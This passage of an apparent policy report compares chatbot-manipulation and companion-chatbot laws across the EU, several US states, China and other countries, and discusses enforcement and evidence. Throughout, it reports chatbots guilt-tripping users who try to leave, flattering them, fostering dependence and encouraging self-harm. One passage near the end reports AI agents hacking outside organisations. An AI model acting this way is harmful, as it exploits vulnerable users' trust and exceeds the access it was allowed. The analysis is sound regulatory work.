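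| Law | What makes a chatbot a companion | Main exclusions | ChatGPT used as a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Human-like, adaptive replies; able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, research or technical assistance; limited video game bots; some voice assistants | Inside |
| New York, 2025 statute | Designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Customer service; systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance | Doubtful |
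| Connecticut, SB 5 | Human-like, adaptive replies; able to sustain a relationship | Much like California's, plus education, some health tools and narrow tools for a single task | Inside |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what it is "capable of", not by what its provider sells it for. ChatGPT meets the definition because it can hold a warm conversation and return to it the next day. The exclusion for productivity tools does not exempt ChatGPT, because it covers only a bot "used only for" the listed purposes. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* stresses the word "only" and warns that the law may cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous purposes. The technology site Built In also reads the definition as including general-purpose chatbots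 that people use for more personal conversations. Read strictly, the definition applies to the product and not to a user's relationship with it, so ChatGPT would be a companion chatbot even for someone who only asks it to correct spelling.

New York's definition is narrower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that, unlike California's, it refers to retaining a user's history and starting unsolicited conversations. ChatGPT can remember its users and discuss their marriages for months. But OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship, that ChatGPT mostly responds to what people write, and that the company markets it mainly as a tool for getting things done. The argument about design would be weaker if ChatGPT regularly asked users, without prompting, how they were coping with a break-up.

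Connecticut excludes business and productivity chatbots only if they have no other use and nobody markets them to consumers as companions. A general-purpose chatbot has other uses, so it does not qualify, however its provider advertises it. It is not a "narrow, task-specific tool" either. The law also excludes companies that supply a model or system to others, to the extent that they do not solely determine how it reaches users. A start-up that builds a companion persona on another company's model would therefore have to comply, but the model's developer would not. In the EU, the developer might share responsibility if it supplied a complete system.

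### Laws that require notices and laws that ban pressure

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers many chatbots but demands fairly little of them. An operator, meaning the company that makes the chatbot available, must do the following:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled
- maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users in crisis to a helpline
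- warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images for these minors and direct suggestions that they engage in sexual conduct

The California law does not prohibit guilt trips or flattery. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) warns that companies complying with it may still violate the laws of Washington and Oregon, which restrict manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged. Unlike Texas, California lets anyone injured by a violation sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

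New York's 2025 statute also relies on notices and crisis protocols, but it requires reminders every three hours for adults as well as minors. These reminders interrupt long conversations, which may be useful, but they do not stop a chatbot from begging users to stay when they try to leave.

Washington and Oregon enacted their companion chatbot laws in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes them as a next generation of rules that also cover product design and how companies optimise engagement. Washington restricts the use of "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors. Examples reported by the privacy association IAPP include imitating a romantic partnership and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship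 going. Users can sue under both laws, as they can in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the formal name of SB 5, contains an unusually detailed list. The state enacted it on 27 May 2026, according to the law firm Hunton, and its rules on companions apply from January 2027. If an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, it must take measures to prevent the chatbot from using manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction" by:

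- prompting the child to use it for emotional support or companionship
- praising the child excessively
- imitating a romantic relationship
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the child wants to stop
- isolating the child from family or friends, or fostering emotional dependence
- encouraging the child to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns
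- asking for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship

An authority applying this list would have a much easier task than one that had to define manipulation. One of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested, "I exist solely for you, remember?", plainly simulates abandonment. The list's reference to excessive praise covers sycophancy, which is hard to bring under the EU ban. The companion apps' promise of "one more thing" is less obviously on the list because it expresses no distress, but it could still count as a statement designed to discourage a break.

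The state does not have to prove that a child suffered harm or made a different decision. The technique must be "intended" to prolong the conversation, but the law does not specify whether that intention must be the company's. However, the operator must take preventive measures, so a company could not simply reply that its chatbot had learned the behaviour by itself. Another clause prohibits optimising engagement in a way that disregards the other rules, so the law can also apply to the rewards used in training.

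An operator's measures need only "meet or exceed industry standards", which may offer little protection if most companion apps use guilt to keep their customers. The law has no equivalent list for adults, who get only the crisis protocol, a ban on the chatbot claiming to be human, and a notice if they might otherwise mistake it for a person.

MultiState reports that some states apply their restrictions to all users, not only those under 18. This means companies don't have to verify ages, while a rule for children alone would give them a reason to collect proof of age from everyone, but it also restricts what adults may want from a companion.

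California has since added stricter rules for children. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, "Adam's Law", named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. According to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), companies must assess the risks of companion chatbots to children, undergo independent audits, and take measures to prevent the chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. By default, children are limited to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Parents can change these limits, or block access for children under 16.

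The time limits apply without proof of manipulation, so they are simple to enforce once a company knows a user's age. They are also crude, because an hour of harmless role play counts the same as an hour in which a chatbot deepens a child's despair. Raine used ChatGPT rather than a specialised companion app, so the legislators evidently had general-purpose chatbots in mind.

### China's ban on emotional manipulation

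China's rules come closest to banning manipulative chatbots for users of all ages. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

Two prohibitions in Article 8 are the most relevant. Providers may not excessively cater to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. They also may not use psychological manipulation or similar methods to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. The World Internet Conference (2026) uses "emotional manipulation" for the second prohibition in its English summary. Article 10 adds that providers may not aim for their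 services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

Together these articles cover both results and aims, much as the EU's manipulation ban covers "the objective, or the effect". Article 8 does not mention intent, but it requires some harm to the user's relationships or interests. The harm need not be significant, so a chatbot that talks somebody into a few unwanted purchases could breach Article 8, although the same losses would be too small for the EU ban to apply.

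The reference to "unreasonable" decisions is a drawback. Unlike the EU ban, the Chinese wording lets officials judge the decision itself, and a person can have good reasons for a choice that officials dislike. This is more worrying because the same article, enforced by the same officials, also protects the state from criticism by prohibiting content that endangers national security or violates "socialist core values".

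Article 19 is more precise. When a user asks to leave by a click, voice command or keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and must not hinder the exit by continuing the interaction. If a typed goodbye counts as such a request, every reply in the companion-app experiment that pressed a departing user to stay would be unlawful. The provider must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of dependence, it must display a prominent notice that the user is talking to AI.

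Providers also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services.

It is unclear whether the measures cover general-purpose chatbots. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China released for comment in December 2025, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, covered any product that imitated human personality and interacted emotionally with the public. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) thought the draft could place significant new burdens on makers of chatbots as well as companions. The final version covers only *ongoing* emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research where these involve no such interaction.

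That last condition prevents a provider from avoiding the rules merely by calling its chatbot a work assistant. A general-purpose chatbot that adopts a personality, remembers its user and comforts them every evening probably falls within the rules. A provider could argue that it supplies answers and that the user created the emotional relationship. The law-journal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the measures for not adequately defining their central concepts and the regulated parties. It recommends a general definition with a list of examples, and separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

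The measures probably do not apply to foreign companies without a Chinese service, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), so they matter less for ChatGPT than for its Chinese competitors. Those competitors must submit a safety assessment before they launch a human-like service or add human-like features to an existing one, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

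Where other laws set no penalty, China fines a provider at most 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct a violation or committing a serious one, and at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms somebody's life or health. The EU's maximum fine is more than a thousand times the larger amount. Chinese authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which would matter far more to a large company than the fine.

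### Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Brazil

Kazakhstan's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, resembles the EU ban most closely. It prohibits systems that use subliminal, manipulative or other methods to substantially distort people's behaviour, limit their ability to make informed decisions, or push them into decisions that could harm them. The prohibition does not require proven intent or "significant" harm.

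Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is narrower. It prohibits using fabricated elements, or simulations of real people and events, to deceive or manipulate people deliberately and systematically in a way that seriously harms their rights and interests. The ban would cover a chatbot that imitates a user's brother to get money out of her, but not one that flatters her in its own voice, because the second chatbot doesn't simulate a real person.

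Brazil's bill, like Texas's, moved toward requiring intent. The 2023 version prohibited subliminal techniques with the objective or the effect of inducing harmful behaviour. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 prohibits systems whose purpose is to induce behaviour that harms health, safety or fundamental rights. The Senate kept "the objective or the effect" for the exploitation of vulnerabilities, however, so that ban can apply without intent.

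None of the three has a separate rule for general-purpose chatbots. Kazakhstan's broad wording suggests that they are covered. In Vietnam and Brazil, a general-purpose provider could argue, as in Texas, that it never meant to manipulate anyone.

### American consumer law as a substitute

The United States has no federal ban on manipulative AI. The nearest equivalent is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and applies to chatbots as to any other product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it.

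A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent or actual harm. A chatbot that conceals a paid recommendation could meet this test. A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test suits pressure that people notice but struggle to resist.

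Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, small harms to many people can together count as "substantial", whereas the EU ban seems to rule out adding up small harms to reach its "significant" threshold. Emotional harm is normally not enough for the FTC, but psychological harm counts under the EU ban. The EU ban is therefore the more promising of the two against a companion chatbot that causes its users months of distress but costs them nothing.

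Campaigners have tried to use these powers against companion apps. In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika, alleging deceptive marketing and a design that encouraged emotional dependence. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. Such an inquiry gathers information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

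Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and attorneys general from eight more states followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported that month. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

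The claim about safety is easier to prove than a claim of manipulation, because a court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew and how its product behaved, without deciding whether flattery impaired anyone's judgement. Private suits over users' deaths have to connect the chatbot to one person's decision, whereas a misleading promise of safety can deceive every parent who reads it. However, a company could respond to such a claim by promising less. Warning users that a chatbot may flatter and mislead them would weaken the deception claim without changing the chatbot. The states could still argue that the product is unfair.

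### The jurisdictions compared

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law and status | Main rule | Intent required? | Harm required? | General-purpose chatbots covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, manipulation ban; in force | Bans techniques that distort decisions | No, on the European Commission's reading | Yes, significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | Yes |
| Texas, HB 149; in force | Bans encouragement of self-harm, violence or crime | Yes | No | Yes |
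| California, SB 243; in force | Notices and crisis protocols | No | Only for private suits | Yes |
| California, SB 1119; signed in September 2026 | Audits, time limits and measures against children's emotional reliance | No | No | Probably |
| New York, 2025 statute; in force | Notices and crisis protocols | No | No | Doubtful |
| Connecticut, SB 5; companion rules apply from January 2027 | Notices and crisis protocols; measures against listed manipulative techniques towards minors | Partly, since the technique must be "intended" to prolong use | No | Yes |
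| China, Interim Measures; in force | Ban emotional manipulation and induced dependence | No | Yes, but not necessarily significant | Probably, if they offer ongoing emotional interaction |
| Kazakhstan, AI law; in force | Bans subliminal and manipulative methods | No | Potential harm is enough | Probably |
| Vietnam, AI law; in force | Bans deceptive simulation and fabrication | Yes | Yes, serious harm | Yes, but rarely caught |
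| Brazil, bill; Senate text of 2024 | Would ban systems meant to induce harmful behaviour | Yes, except for exploiting vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes, but rarely caught |
| United States, FTC Act; in force | Bans unfair or deceptive business practices | No | Only for unfairness, where it must be substantial | Yes |

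## Who enforces the ban and what evidence they can get

The attorney general alone enforces Texas's AI law. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and the best-known chatbots. National *market surveillance authorities*, which check that products on sale comply with EU rules, supervise most other AI systems.

### Which authority handles which chatbot

The original Act already gave the AI Office powers over a system whose provider had also developed the model beneath it. The European Union's amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended these powers and made them exclusive. The AI Office alone now supervises the provider of an AI system in two situations:

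- The same company, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the system and its general-purpose model.
- The system is a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, or forms part of one.

ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds, because OpenAI develops its models and the Commission has designated it a very large search engine. If OpenAI persuaded a court that the designation covers only web searches, the AI Office would still be responsible for the whole product because OpenAI develops the models.

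| Chatbot | Who supervises it under Article 5 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | AI Office |
| A start-up's companion app, built on another company's model | National authority |
| The same companion, built into a very large social network | AI Office |
| A finished chatbot that an insurer buys from the model's developer | AI Office for the developer, national authority for the insurer |
| A talking toy whose maker also trained the model | National authority, because toys are among the exceptions |

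A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of manipulating people can't open its own case against OpenAI, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. This spares OpenAI 27 parallel investigations and keeps the evidence in one place. But if the AI Office is too busy or too cautious to act, nobody else can enforce the ban against the most widely used chatbots.

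The AI Office has modest resources. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that only about 40 people work in the office's AI safety unit. The Associated Press article *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the office in July.

### Countries without an authority

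Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, only nine had clearly done so, according to the Future of Life Institute's tracker. Twelve had made partial progress, such as a draft law. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed none.

The tracker counts Denmark among the nine because of a law passed in 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish news report from August, quotes the responsible ministry as saying it was still working on appointing supervisors, after a bill lapsed because of an election. The report concerns the Act's transparency rules, so the 2025 law may cover only the parts that applied earlier, including the bans.

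These gaps matter most for small companion apps, which the AI Office does not normally supervise. The ban still applies to an app's provider in Austria, but without an authority there, nobody can investigate the app on behalf of Austrian users. Another country's authority can act against the same app in its own market. The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a member state, though these tend to be slow.

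### When fines became possible, and how large they are

For the first six months of the ban, companies that breached Article 5 risked no fine under the Act. The penalty rules for banned practices began to apply on 2 August 2025, but each member state had to write them into national law and appoint an authority to impose the penalties. The AI Office received its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

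*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine for breaching the duties on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7%. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.4 billion for manipulating users through its chatbot, but up to €600 million for failing to assess manipulation as a systemic risk of its model.

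For small and medium-sized companies, the *lower* of the two figures applies. A companion app company with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000. The amending regulation extends this rule to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, but not to their fines for banned practices.

The AI Office can also order a company to correct a chatbot or withdraw it from the market. If the company does not comply, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the €20 billion company. The office has five years from the end of a continuing breach to impose a fine. Under draft rules, each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

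### What investigators can demand

The AI Office can start with a *simple request* for information. The company doesn't have to answer, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The company must answer a request made by formal decision. Officials can also inspect business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and order a company to preserve data and give them access to its system. They cannot search an office in San Francisco, so they depend on orders backed by daily penalties to get records kept there.

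National authorities have broadly similar powers. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists access to documentation, data sets and source code among these powers, but the Act's specific provisions on data sets and source code concern high-risk systems, and most chatbots are not high-risk. For an ordinary chatbot, an authority would have to rely on its general power to demand technical documents and data, and a company might dispute how far that power goes.

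Each kind of evidence helps with a different part of the case:

| Evidence | What it helps to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, design documents and marketing | The technique, and whether somebody chose it | Companies rarely write down a manipulative aim |
| Training objectives and user ratings | That the technique is purposeful and not a fluke | A reward for long conversations doesn't show how the chatbot prolonged them |
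| Conversation logs | The technique, and what one user was about to decide | Privacy law limits access, and the provider may have deleted them |
| Trials comparing two versions of the chatbot | Distorted decisions across a group | Companies usually measure sales or time spent, not understanding |
| Internal safety tests and user complaints | That the provider could foresee harm and took too few precautions | A company that never tested has no results |
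| Access to the chatbot and its model | That the behaviour is a pattern | The version that did the damage may be gone |
| Staff interviews | Intent, and who knew about the problem | The relevant engineers may work outside the EU |
| Whistleblower reports | Intent, and which documents to ask for | One employee may have seen only part of the picture |
| Medical, bank and employment records | Significant harm | The provider does not have them |

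Regulators can probably obtain training objectives most easily from the largest developers. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document what they designed the model to optimise, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. A start-up that builds a companion chatbot on somebody else's model has no equivalent duty, and the Act doesn't require it to keep logs either unless its system is high-risk.

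Investigators may need an order to preserve evidence within days of a model's release. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o less than a week after releasing it. If a developer deletes such a version, investigators can no longer test how it would have answered a more vulnerable but otherwise identical user.

Authorities can also gather some evidence without the company's help. EU market surveillance law lets them obtain products under a cover identity. An inspector could open an account with a companion app, pose as a lonely 15-year-old and record how the app responds to "goodnight". This is an easy way to show that the app uses a manipulative technique, but it doesn't prove that the technique distorts users' behaviour, because the inspector is only pretending to be persuaded.

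People inside and around the industry can also volunteer information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. A start-up could use the reporting channel if its companion chatbot manipulates users because of how the underlying model was trained.

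The Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, but Recital 32 of the amending regulation allows officials to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Without OpenAI's consent, this rule could prevent the AI Office from using the company's Digital Services Act risk assessments in an AI Act case against ChatGPT, and the office might have to request the same documents again. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose analysis Uuk summarises, wants the two enforcement teams to connect their risk assessments.

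A case can end without a ruling. The company sees the AI Office's preliminary findings and may offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding before closing the case. If a company promised to stop its chatbot from guilt-tripping users, users would benefit quickly. But nobody would learn whether the guilt-tripping had breached Article 5, and other companies would have no precedent to follow.

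### Reading private conversations

Conversation logs are the most direct evidence of manipulation, but also the most intrusive, partly because users write about friends and relatives who never agreed to it. The amending regulation confirms that EU law on data protection, privacy and the confidentiality of communications applies to personal data handled under the AI Act. An authority may therefore collect only the data it needs, and cannot collect every conversation in case some turn out to be manipulative.

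An authority could often measure how common manipulation is from a sample of conversations without names. If 1% of a chatbot's conversations contain guilt trips, the authority could estimate that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points from 10,000 randomly chosen conversations. A random sample is less useful if the chatbot manipulates only a few people. If those people accounted for 2% of conversations, as the vulnerable users did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, only about 200 of the 10,000 conversations would be theirs, and the authority would have to identify those conversations from some of the most sensitive details in the logs.

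The authority could instead have the provider run the search on its own servers and hand over only the relevant passages. That protects users better but relies on the company under investigation to search honestly, so the authority would want independent experts to check the method. For a case about one person, the simplest solution is to ask that person for their conversations. Data protection law entitles users to a copy of their personal data, which they can then give to an investigator.

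### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, there is no known decision, investigation or formal complaint against a chatbot under either manipulation ban. Authorities do not have to announce every complaint, so some may be pending.

The AI Office's first enforcement work concerns matters other than manipulation. Mätzler reports that on 24 August it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the requests address security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research and testing covers the hacking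 incidents, but that defence would be of little use in a manipulation case about a chatbot already on sale.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November a forum of outside advisers considered AI companions as a possible topic for its work, and that member states compared their experience with prohibited practices.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that chatbots comply. The AI Office had held its powers for only four months, and several countries had no authority. A regulator choosing its first case may also prefer a breach that is easier to prove, such as a missing notice that the user is talking to a machine.

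### What users can do without an authority

Anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, whether or not they were harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the person to an investigation or a decision. The Act also contains no right to compensation, so a harmed user has to seek it under other laws.

In the Commission's view, Article 5 has direct effect, so affected people can invoke it in a national court and ask for an injunction to stop the practice. They would still have to prove every condition of the ban, usually with only their own conversations as evidence.

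Since 27 July 2026, approved consumer organisations have been able to enforce the AI Act through representative actions. An organisation seeking only to stop a practice does not have to prove that any particular consumer suffered a loss or that the company was at fault. It could therefore rely on group evidence such as a randomised trial, but it would still need to show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely.

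**Product liability.** The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the chatbot was defective and caused damage, but not that it used a banned technique. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial loss. It could help parents whose child died after a chatbot encouraged him to harm himself, but not a man whose chatbot flattered him into spending his savings on an invention that could not work. A chatbot launched before the cutoff may be covered if a later update changed it enough to count as a new product.

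If a sales bot misleads consumers into signing a contract, they may be able to cancel it or claim damages under consumer law. Users can also seek compensation if a company misused their personal data. For other financial losses, they depend on national liability law, which varies by country and often requires proof of fault.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argues that the Commission has neglected AI liability. Other members have proposed adding liability rules to fill gaps in the AI Act.
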